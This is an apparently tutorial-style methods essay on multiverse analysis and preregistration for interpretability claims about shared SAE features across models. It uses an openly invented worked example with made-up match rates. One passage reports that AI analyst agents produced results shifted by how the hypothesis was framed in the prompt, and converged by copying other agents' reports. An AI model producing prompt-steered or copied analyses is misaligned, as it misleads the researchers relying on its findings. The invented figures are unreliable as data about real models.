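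Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the software lacked some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. But adding options can also lower the flip rate. If 2,000 additional specifications all gave the most common statement, its share would rise from 41% to 53%, and the flip rate would fall to about 65%. The flip rate therefore depends on which specifications are included and on the choice to weight them equally.

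## Building a multiverse analysis for a claim about shared features

A universality study needs more planning than Mahale's study of circuits, because it compares two models and someone has to train a new dictionary for every option that affects training. Take the claim that more than half of the SAE features at a given layer of model A have a counterpart in model B. The design below is an illustration. Its options mostly come from published studies, but all its results are invented. The procedure is:

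1. Fix the quantity that every specification will estimate.
2. List the choices, and admit an option only if a published study used it or there is a good argument for it.
3. Give any choice that changes the question its own analysis.
4. Nest any choice that exists only under certain options of another choice.
5. Add a null baseline that repeats the whole analysis.
6. Run every specification and record the failures.
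7. Report the range of results, the share that support the claim, the flip rate and the contribution of each choice.

### Fixing the question

Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) point out in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* that the spread of results reflects the choice of method only if every specification estimates the same quantity, or at least a comparable one. Here that quantity is the match rate, which is the percentage of A's sufficiently active features (those that fire often enough to compare) that have a counterpart in B firing on the same text. The percentage of B's features with a counterpart in A would be a different quantity. The claim holds if the match rate is above 50%.

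Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, follow Del Giudice and Gangestad in combining only interchangeable options and analysing the rest separately. For example, when they re-analysed a study of German politicians' language, they made separate plots for a regression on party averages and a model that kept the individual data, because the two had different estimands.

This rule excludes several tempting options from the example. Dropping features that fire on punctuation would narrow the claim to the remaining features. Searching all of B's layers for a counterpart would test a weaker claim than searching one layer. Checking that matched features have the same effect on the output would test a stronger claim. Li suggests reporting the share of pairs that pass such a test alongside the share with high similarity.

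SAE width and type are harder to classify, because nobody knows which setting recovers the features a model really uses. The claim doesn't include a width or type, so the example varies both, but a full report would also give the results for each width and type separately.

### Choosing the options

| Choice | Options | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | correlation of feature strengths; Jaccard overlap of active tokens | neither needs shared coordinates |
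| Matching rule | nearest neighbour; Hungarian; mutual nearest neighbour | published studies use all three |
| Cut-off | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | Peng and colleagues used these four |
| Minimum firing | 15, 50 or 150 tokens in a sample of 10 million | Tian and colleagues required 15 examples; higher minimums make correlations more reliable |
| Width | 8,192; 16,384; 32,768 | common sizes in published work |
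| SAE type | ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK | all in common use, with different stability across seeds |
| SAE seed | five random starts | no seed is better than another |

The design compares only SAEs of equal width, because with unequal widths the matching rule would change the question.

Each similarity measure needs its own cut-offs, because the same number is a stricter test for Jaccard overlap than for correlation. Suppose two rare features fire equally often, at a constant strength, and share a proportion s of their active tokens. Their correlation is about s, but their Jaccard overlap is s/(2 − s). Correlation cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 therefore correspond to Jaccard cut-offs of 0.33, 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67. Using 0.7 for both would make the Jaccard results look like evidence against the claim when they only reflect a stricter test.

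Nesting also prevents duplicates. The re-analysis of politicians' language had 960 specifications. Its 28 versions of trained classifiers could each use either of two training sets, but its 24 versions of prompted language models needed no training data. Crossing every choice with every other would have produced 1,248 specifications, 288 of them duplicates, and the prompted models would have made up 46% of the total instead of 30%. In the SAE example, only TopK SAEs have k, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have a penalty weight. The design avoids this problem by setting every SAE to the same average number of active features.

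### Counting specifications and dictionaries

The options multiply to 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 3,240 specifications. Only width, type and seed affect training, so the study needs 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 SAEs per model, or 90 in all. Each SAE for model A is compared with the SAE for model B that has the same width, type and seed number. Each of these 45 SAE pairs needs two tables of similarities, one for each measure, which makes 90 tables. Applying three matching rules and three firing minimums to each table gives 810 sets of feature pairs, and applying four cut-offs to each set gives the 3,240 results.

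The amount of computation an extra option requires therefore depends on where it comes in the process. A fifth cut-off would add 810 specifications and almost no computation, while a fourth width would add 1,080 and require training 15 more SAEs per model. Comparing every seed for A with every seed for B would raise the total to 16,200 specifications without any more training.

If even 45 SAEs per model are too many, Linde and colleagues recommend a "mini-multiverse" that covers only the most important choices. Selecting those choices is itself a researcher degree of freedom, so they advise preregistering the selection.

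### Adding baselines and handling failures

Researchers can build the null baseline by shuffling one model's documents and repeating all 3,240 comparisons, which gives a chance match rate for each specification. The rate could be well above zero for the lowest firing minimum, because a feature that fires on 15 tokens has thousands of possible partners and may match one by chance. A control with random-weight versions of both models would need another 90 SAEs, or 30 if it used only one SAE type.

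The SAEs already trained also show how often A's features match when only the SAE seed changes, which indicates how high a match rate with B to expect. Five seeds give ten pairs of model A SAEs for each combination of SAE width and type, or 90 pairs in all.

A multiverse analysis should record which analyses fail to give a result, because uneven failures can favour one conclusion. In Linde and colleagues' re-analysis, one language model failed to classify more than half of the sentences under every setting, and the missing answers were unevenly spread across the political parties being compared. Mahale's rule for choosing a circuit size discarded 0.3% of specifications under one metric and 78% under another. The first metric was used in a quarter of the planned specifications but in 52% of those that gave a result.

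### Drawing and reading the curve

To make the example easy to check, suppose the average match rate is 53.5% and each option raises or lowers it by a fixed number of percentage points:

| Choice | Effect of each option, in points | Share of variance in match rate | Flip rate if everyone made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8) | +16, +6, −4, −18 | 79% | 0.16 |
| SAE type (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK) | +6, 0, −6 | 12% | 0.46 |
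| Width (smallest to largest) | +4, 0, −4 | 5% | 0.47 |
| Similarity measure (correlation, Jaccard) | +2, −2 | 2% | 0.48 |
| SAE seed (1 to 5) | +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 | 1% | 0.48 |
| Matching rule (nearest, Hungarian, mutual) | +1, 0, −1 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| Minimum firing (15, 50, 150) | −1, 0, +1 | 0.3% | 0.48 |

Two researchers could publish opposite conclusions about the same two models even if both used the conventional cut-off of 0.7, Hungarian matching, a minimum of 50 tokens and the third seed. If one chose narrow ReLU SAEs and correlation, the match rate would be 53.5 − 4 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 61.5%. If the other chose wide TopK SAEs and Jaccard overlap, it would be 53.5 − 4 − 6 − 4 − 2 = 37.5%.

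The specification curve for this example needs a horizontal line at 50% and a row of marks for each of the 23 options. The curve would rise from 19.5% to 85.5%, with a median of 54.5%, and cross the line after 1,296 results. Marks for the 0.8 cut-off would cluster on the left and marks for 0.5 on the right, while marks for each seed would spread almost evenly.

Such a plot becomes hard to read with thousands of specifications. In *IPMAN*, Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) propose a decision tree instead. It repeatedly splits the results by whichever choice best separates high results from low ones, then removes the splits that explain little. In this example, the tree would first separate cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 from those of 0.7 and 0.8. Its first three splits would all involve the cut-off and together account for 79% of the variance. The tree shows which choices matter, but not whether the options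 are defensible.

Of the 3,240 specifications, 1,944 (60%) support the claim, so the flip rate is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. Flip rates are directly comparable only when the number of possible conclusions is the same, and Mahale's rate of 0.73 comes from results with nine possible statements rather than two conclusions. With k possible conclusions, the flip rate is highest when all are equally common, at about 1 − 1/k. That maximum is 0.5 here and 0.89 for Mahale, so the flip rate here is 96% of its maximum, compared with 82% for Mahale's. Adding a third conclusion here, such as "undecided", would raise the maximum to 0.67.

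### Measuring the contribution of each choice

The variance shares in the table come from the effects beside them. For the cut-off, the variance is (16² + 6² + 4² + 18²)/4 = 158. The variances for all seven choices add up to 200, so the cut-off accounts for 79%.

This simple sum works only because the effects in the example never depend on one another. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, give two measures that work when they do:

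main effect = variance of the average result for each option

total effect = average variance when only this choice changes

The total effect includes interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose switching either choice P or choice Q always changes the result by 5 points, but the direction depends on the other choice. Switching a third choice, R, always changes the result by 4 points in the same direction. The effects of P and Q each average to zero, so a regression without interaction terms gives both zero importance and ranks R first. Ranking by total effect correctly puts P and Q above R.

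Real analyses contain interactions like this. Of the seven choices in the study of hurricane names, whether to use the logarithm of damage had the third-largest total effect but almost no main effect. A linear regression on the choices explained only 49% of the variance in the results, so its coefficients were a poor guide to which choices mattered. Rewolinski and colleagues argue that there is no reason to fit a model to a complete multiverse, because every result is already known.

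Average influence can also hide a rare but large effect. In one of their constructed examples, a choice made no difference except in 32 of 4,096 specifications, where it lowered accuracy by 30 points. That choice ranked last of twelve by average influence but first by largest effect. A researcher who wants to know how badly a universality claim could fail should therefore report the largest change from each choice as well as the average.

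In the SAE example, interactions appear when we look at the conclusion instead of the match rate. Changing only the SAE type reverses the conclusion for 288 of the 1,080 combinations of the other choices. These reversals occur mostly at the 0.7 cut-off, where many match rates are close to 50%, and never at 0.5. Changing only the cut-off reverses the conclusion for 806 of 810 combinations.

The analysis choice that most affects an intermediate result may not be the one that most affects the conclusion. In Mahale's study, the choice of metric mattered most for the conclusion but explained only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size, while the interaction between the type of ablation and the corrupted prompt explained 79%. Researchers should therefore measure how much each choice affects the quantity that appears in the claim.

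Interpretability researchers have used a similar approach to study explanations of SAE features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model explain each feature and another score the explanation. They varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the explaining model and the wording, and compared three types of SAE. The random sample of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in one type of score on Pythia-160M, while the SAE type accounted for less than 7%.

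Some comparisons between SAE types can still be reliable, because random errors in the scores of individual features partly cancel out over hundreds of features. The errors are a bigger problem for anyone who picks out the best features. On three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict. The text collection can also shift the average, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 for the same type of score.

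### Avoiding misleading summaries

The 3,240 results are not independent, because they come from 45 pairs of SAEs and only two language models. If we treated them as independent, the 60% support would have a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 62%, and adding more near-identical options would narrow it further. Mahale calculated intervals by resampling specifications, and cautions that they describe only the specifications in the study. To generalise to other models, researchers have to include more models.

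Counting every specification equally is also a choice, and the result depends on which options are included. In the example, leaving out the 0.5 cut-off lowers support from 60% to 47%, so most specifications no longer support the claim. Adding a 0.4 cut-off instead raises support to 68%. Researchers can give better-justified options more weight. For example, giving the 0.7 cut-off half the total weight would put support at 56%. They should choose the weights before seeing the results and also report the equally weighted figure.

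The cut-off's large contribution is not a discovery about the two models. Under all three matching rules in the example, raising the cut-off can only remove matches, so the match rate has to fall or stay the same. How much of the variance this explains depends on how far apart the cut-offs are. With only 0.6 and 0.7, the cut-off's share would fall from 79% to 37%. It is more informative to draw a separate curve for each cut-off:

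| Cut-off | Specifications that support the claim | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 810 of 810 (100%) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 748 of 810 (92%) | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 382 of 810 (47%) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 of 810 (0.5%) | 0.01 |

The separate curves show a clear answer at every cut-off except 0.7. Standardising the cut-off reduces the flip rate from 0.48 to 0.16 on average, but standardising on 0.7 would raise it to 0.50.

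Pooled figures can even reverse the result within every group, as they did for Mahale's circuits of different sizes. In a complete set of specifications, each option meets the same combinations of the others, but failed or skipped runs can upset this balance. Suppose most of the ReLU runs that finished used the largest width, and most of the TopK runs used the smallest. These counts of specifications that support the claim are also invented:

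| SAE type | Smallest width | Largest width | Both widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 95 of 100 (95%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |
| TopK | 360 of 400 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 370 of 500 (74%) |

ReLU has more support at each width but much less overall, only because more of its runs used the width with low match rates.

Each specification also has its own uncertainty, which a curve of single estimates leaves out. A match rate of 52% with a standard error of 1 point is better evidence for the claim than the same rate with a standard error of 4 points. Saraceno and Calcagnì therefore represent each specification by a probability distribution and measure the distance between distributions. Those two results are 3 points apart under their suggested default distance if the distributions are normal, even though both estimates are 52%. In the SAE example, researchers could estimate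 this uncertainty by resampling documents.

### Saving computation

Researchers can often learn which choices matter without running every specification. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, tested three ways to sample them. Uniform sampling picks specifications at random. Round-robin sampling cycles through the options and picks a specification that uses each one. Sketching favours the specifications most informative about a linear model of the results. On average, about 20% of the specifications were enough to estimate accurately how sensitive the results were to each choice. In the best case, round-robin sampling and sketching were twice as fast as uniform sampling. Their software updates the estimates during the run, so researchers can stop early if they notice a mistake.

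Uniform sampling would save almost nothing in the SAE example, because all 90 SAEs would still need training. Each pair of SAEs appears in 72 specifications, so a random 20% sample of the specifications (648) would miss any given pair with probability about 0.8⁷², or one in ten million. Sampling the SAEs and running all 72 analyses on each pair would be better. Each model would then need nine SAEs, one for each combination of width and type, plus four more seeds of one combination to estimate how much seeds matter. This reduces the total from 90 SAEs to 26, but it assumes that seeds matter about equally for every width and type.

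A surrogate model can help when a choice has a continuous range, such as the penalty weight or the amount of training data. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, used a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They ran an initial set of experiments, fitted the model, chose the next experiments to reduce the total uncertainty as much as possible, and repeated the process. Ordinary tuning would concentrate on the settings with the best results and reveal little about the rest.

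They applied the method to a dispute over whether Adam, a popular training algorithm, works better than stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For one image classifier, the learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two algorithms. Another setting, thought important in earlier replications, had almost no effect.

Their second study, on whether larger training batches reduce accuracy on new data, is less conclusive. Of 224 runs, 124 failed to converge or to reach the required training accuracy. Based on the remaining runs, the odds in favour of an interaction between batch size and learning rate were about 1.7 to 1, which is weak evidence.

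Rewolinski and colleagues' objection to surrogate models does not apply in the same way here, because most of the possible settings remain untested. But a surrogate that fits badly can still mislead, so researchers should leave some completed runs out of the fitting and check how well the surrogate predicts them. They do not need a surrogate for cut-offs or matching rules, because testing every option takes little compute.

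### Using AI agents to generate specifications

AI agents can now carry out many complete analyses at low cost. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, with the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate fixed in advance. An AI auditor accepted 67% of them, but the accepted analyses still disagreed, in some cases about the direction of the effect.

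The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the researchers told the agents to search hard for support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Auditing did not remove this difference. A researcher could therefore obtain a favourable multiverse by changing the prompt, even if each analysis in it looks sound.

Running more agents does not guarantee a wider range of methods. In a pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about financial markets. All 150 estimated a trend by ordinary least squares. In a similar study, 58% of human teams had used an approach that no agent tried. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice. Written reviews by other agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated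 reports greatly reduced disagreement among agents that used the same kind of measure, but mainly because they copied the reports.

Gao and Xiao therefore stopped collecting independent analyses and divided the work among specialised agents. The first agent lists the possible choices for a published study. The second judges which options are valid and sets the significance test before anyone sees an estimate. The third runs the specifications, and the fourth checks the code. For ten published management studies, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The resulting 1,755 specifications cost $553 in total, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per study.

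The share of specifications that supported the published conclusion, by producing a significant result in the same direction, ranged from 0% to 78% across studies. In each of the eight studies with at least one supporting specification, changing one choice could move this share by at least 15 percentage points. The share is not enough on its own to judge a conclusion. In one study, the conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

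The results also depended on which company's model was used. When a second company's model repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict for six of the ten studies. For one of the others, support was 46% instead of 10%, because the second model never suggested a control that the first had included in every specification. Gao and Xiao recommend combining suggestions from several models. In the SAE example, researchers would pool the suggested options and have a person approve the list before anyone calculates a match rate.

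A prepared list of choices can miss decisions that analysts make but don't mention. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses did not fit the prepared categories. Their system extracts each decision from finished code and reports, groups alternatives that answer the same question, and flags decisions that appear in the code but not in the report. In an SAE study, one such decision might be whether to rescale activations before training.

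Balaji and colleagues have human reviewers decide uncertain groupings. The display shows them where the analyses differ but not how each option changes the result, so they cannot favour the options that give the answer they want.

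## Preregistering, reporting and judging a universality study

Researchers can keep a preferred answer out of an analysis by hiding the results from whoever chooses the analysis options. They can also preregister the study, which means recording their question, analysis and decision rule, with a date, before they see any results. Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed it for natural language processing (NLP) in *Preregistering NLP research*, but *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues do not require it.

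### What to fix in advance

A preregistration for a universality study needs at least six entries. This one is invented:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | More than half of the SAE features in layer 6 of one Pythia-160M seed have a counterpart in layer 6 of another |
| Measure | Correlation of feature strengths on 10 million tokens of web text, with Hungarian matching |
| Cut-off | 0.7 |
| Null | The same matching after shuffling one model's documents |
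| Exclusions | Features that fire on fewer than 50 tokens, and no others |
| Decision rule | Supported if the 95% interval for the match rate is entirely above 50%, contradicted if entirely below, inconclusive if it includes 50%, undefined if the chance match rate exceeds 5% |

With this record, a researcher who finds a match rate of 45% can still drop the punctuation features or try a cut-off of 0.6, but readers will know that the researcher decided to do so after seeing the result.

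The four verdicts follow Richards (2026), *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, a preregistered study of Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy here is the rotation that remains after carrying a small frame around a closed loop, divided by the loop's area. Richards predicted more holonomy on planes spanned by two active SAE features than on mixed planes, which are spanned by one active and one inactive feature. The active planes had roughly a quarter less, and the whole confidence interval lay on the wrong side of the threshold, so the verdict was "falsified". Richards also predicted that holonomy would rise steadily from random to mixed to active planes. The verdict on that prediction was "undefined" because the three types could not be compared at the same magnitude. Without a preregistered rule, it would have been easy to drop the random planes or present the reversal as the expected result.

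### One registered plan is still one specification

Richards's verdict covers one layer, one SAE and one model. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) compare the possible analyses to a decision tree and point out that a preregistered conclusion still covers only one leaf. In the invented SAE example, one researcher could have preregistered the analysis that gives a match rate of 61.5% and another the analysis that gives 37.5%, and they would still have disagreed.

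Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of specification. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. She proposes preregistering the full set of specifications, called the multiverse, along with the rule for combining their results. Mahale did this for circuits with a dated public commit before the main run. For a universality claim, the rule might require support from at least 90% of specifications at each cut-off between 0.6 and 0.8.

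Preregistration also cannot fix a bad measure. A researcher can register linear CKA, follow the plan and report a score of 0.91 for two networks that share only one direction in eleven.

### Keeping exploration open

Researchers need to look at some similarities before they can register a sensible cut-off, so the usual solution is to explore freely on one part of the material and test the final plan once on the rest. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on the exploratory seeds. Every setting has a true match rate of 50%, and the measured rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring setting will average about 56% on the exploratory seeds but 50% on held-out seeds.

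What to hold out depends on the claim:

- **Text** costs almost nothing to hold out, but new text tests only whether the result depends on the sample. Whole documents should go to one side or the other.
- **SAE seeds** test whether the result survives retraining the dictionary. Researchers can train them after registering the plan, so nobody can have seen them beforehand.
- **Layers** make a weak test when they are neighbours, because each layer of a transformer adds to the output of the previous one and much of the signal carries over.
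- **Model seeds** are what a claim about independently trained networks needs, and they are the scarcest.

Splitting a small set of models between exploration and confirmation weakens the test. Finding a feature in all nine Pythia seeds rules out a true proportion below 72%, but if three seeds are used for exploration, finding it in all six remaining seeds rules out only proportions below 61%.

Material no longer counts as held out once someone changes the analysis because of it. Richards corrected a specification error in the design before seeing any experimental data, used only points reserved for piloting, and recorded the change. Researchers who expect to need such changes can register rules for making them. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder test items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. An SAE study could register that it will double the training data if more than a fifth of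 the pilot features are dead.

A held-out test can also limit a finding without overturning it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns cues in evaluation data that reveal the answer without the explanation. In preregistered follow-ups, one cue reappeared in 500 more GPT-2 features, but the position cue did not appear in Gemma. The researchers added these results to the original record without changing the rules.

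### A paper with two conclusions

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) shows how the same results can support opposite conclusions when no rule set beforehand determines which metrics count. Baker and Li added random noise to the feature strengths of a TopK SAE, hoping to push features apart and organise them better. On Pythia-70M, the modified SAE preserved the model's predictions less well and had many more dead features, but it did better on two benchmarks of how cleanly features separate concepts. They describe these results as "disproving our initial hypothesis" in the introduction, but as confirming it in the conclusion. Each statement fits some of the metrics.

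No number of new seeds can settle a disagreement between metrics that measure different things, such as reconstruction and the separation of concepts. Suppose a follow-up study registered the same metrics and tested 13 seeds that were not used in the pilot runs. That would be enough to distinguish a consistent difference from noise, since a difference equally likely to go either way would have the same sign in all 13 seeds only about once in 4,096 attempts. But the metrics could still disagree, so the plan has to specify in advance which metric will be used to judge the claim, or that a split result will leave it undecided.

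### Four numerical bars

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical bars for explaining a network before analysing it. The network was a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. McCann first tested the explanation on that network, then tested whether it carried over to four others trained from different seeds:

| What the bar compares | Threshold | Same network | Other seeds |
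|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured effects of removal (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The explanation failed only one test on the original network, and that was the only real test. The weights match perfectly because McCann used the trained network itself, with labels added, as the explanation. The two correlations are high because McCann changed the method. The original plan predicted each component's effect from a gradient, and across five seeds the correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which equal the measured effect by a mathematical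 identity, apart from small numerical errors.

McCann calls these passes trivial and reports the output result as a near miss instead of loosening the threshold. However, McCann lists only one deviation from the plan, a different form of regularisation, but also changed the predictor, the kind of explanation and the number of test samples. Fixing a threshold in advance offers little protection if the researcher can still change the quantity compared with it.

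The failures between seeds were more useful because they led McCann to propose that separately trained networks hold the same information in rotated coordinates. Without correction, an SAE trained on one network reconstructed most inner layers of another worse than predicting the average activation would. After a fitted rotation, it captured at least 97% of the variance in the bracket networks and 85–99% in Pythia-70m. McCann had not used the nine Pythia seeds to form the hypothesis, so they were a new test of it.

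But reconstruction is a weak test of shared features. In the bracket networks, the same SAE also captured 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. When McCann compared individual features in Pythia after the rotation, only 15–51% of features, depending on the layer, had activations correlated above 0.5 across seeds. The evidence supports a claim that the spaces are similar better than a claim that the dictionaries are universal.

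McCann also reports that, before any rotation, the best decoder cosines between SAE features from different Pythia seeds averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions should be about 0.16. The cosines may be this high because the SAEs started from the same random directions and moved little during training. Comparing the decoders with their own starting points would test this, but none of the four bars required such a baseline.

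### Standards for reporting

Several proposals cover what a paper should report, whether or not the study was preregistered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to declare the task, report uncertainty and test against explicit computational nulls. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or a later addition whose rule the researchers wrote before seeing the result. It reports a gain of 6.4 points as "unclear" because the registered threshold was 8.25.

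Researchers can test stability under resampling by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits. This shows how much a result depends on the particular texts, but not how much it depends on the SAE seed or the cut-off, unless they vary those too.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring cross-seed agreement, the average similarity between the sets of features found in every pair of runs with different seeds. This average can hide an unusual run. If four of five runs agree with one another at 0.8 and the fifth agrees with each of them at 0.3, the average over the ten pairs is 0.6, the same as if every pair agreed at 0.6. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the agreement for each pair, or by reporting each feature's chance of reappearing, which Gerasimov and colleagues call its stability.

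Barez and colleagues also propose a measure of sensitivity to settings:

sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / mean result

They describe lower values as a sign of a more robust finding, but ask only for "reasonable" settings, without a rule for how far these should extend. The ratio depends heavily on that range. Here are the average match rates from the invented SAE example, with two more cut-offs added at the ends:

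| Cut-offs tried | Match rates | Highest − lowest | Mean | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7 | 59.5%, 49.5% | 10 | 54.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 69.5%, 59.5%, 49.5%, 35.5% | 34 | 53.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 77.5%, 69.5%, 59.5%, 49.5%, 35.5%, 17.5% | 60 | 51.5 | 1.17 |

The networks are the same in every row, but the researcher who checked most thoroughly gets the worst score. This happens even when the settings have no effect. If match rates average 50% and vary only by seed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected ratio rises from about 0.05 for two runs to about 0.12 for ten.

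Dividing the range of results by their mean also makes the ratio depend on whether a study reports matched or unmatched features. Match rates of 90% and 95% give a ratio of 0.05, but the same results reported as 10% and 5% unmatched give 0.67. The ratio also doesn't show whether the conclusion changes. Results from 55% to 90% all support the claim that more than half of features match, while results from 45% to 55% fall on both sides of that threshold, although their ratio is much lower. The ratio is useful for comparing methods tested on an identical list of settings. Otherwise, the lowest and highest results, the settings that produced them and the share of results on each side of the threshold are more informative.

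### Objections

*Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers associated preregistration with longer projects and more stress but still recommended it overall. In an SAE study, writing the plan takes little time compared with training the dictionaries. The main burden is repeating everything across seeds and settings, and Barez and colleagues concede that their full set of tests may be prohibitive for large-scale studies. In that case, a small study with a narrow claim is better than a broad claim tested once.

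Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration helps when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that such cheap, quick runs make it easier to search for a favourable result without anyone noticing. Her point applies directly to the choice of cut-offs and filters in a universality study.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, worry that preregistration could hinder discovery. Much good work starts from curiosity about a model, with no hypothesis to register. Researchers can label such work exploratory, but Søgaard and colleagues also warn that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors will steer students towards safe confirmatory projects. To counter that incentive, journals and conferences would have to keep accepting exploratory work on equal terms with confirmatory work.

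Registration can also become a formality. A researcher could try everything, register the version that worked and then "test" it. This is particularly easy in interpretability because the models are already public. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, which helps only if they are honest. The record may also be weak. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states plainly that "pre-registered" means a dated file in the project's own repository. A public registry is harder to alter. Testing on dictionaries trained after the registration date is a stronger safeguard, because they are hard to search beforehand.

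Few models are available with several training seeds, and better study procedures can't make up for this, because testing on held-out text or retraining SAEs with different seeds is no substitute for testing on new models. For now, most preregistered claims will have to be about Pythia and a few similar families.

### Questions for a reader

1. Which models, layers and texts does the claim cover? A vague answer often hides a result from one model family presented as a fact about neural networks.
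2. Would the score fall if the claim were false? If not, the measure may be tracking one dominant direction, or the test may be one that cannot fail.
3. What does the whole analysis give for shuffled inputs and for untrained networks? Without these baselines, layer width or simple token patterns can pass for shared learning.
4. How many features do two SAEs trained on the same model share? This catches differences between SAE seeds that the authors attribute to the models.
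5. What share of features survived the filters, and did any filter depend on whether features matched? Such a filter can raise the match rate by removing the disagreements.
6. Does the conclusion hold at nearby cut-offs? If it reverses between 0.6 and 0.8, it describes the cut-off as much as the networks.
7. How many analyses did the authors run, and how many failed or went unreported? A large gap suggests selection, deliberate or not.
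8. When did they fix the decision rule, and what did they change afterwards? This catches verdicts fitted to the results and thresholds that survived only because the quantity being measured changed.
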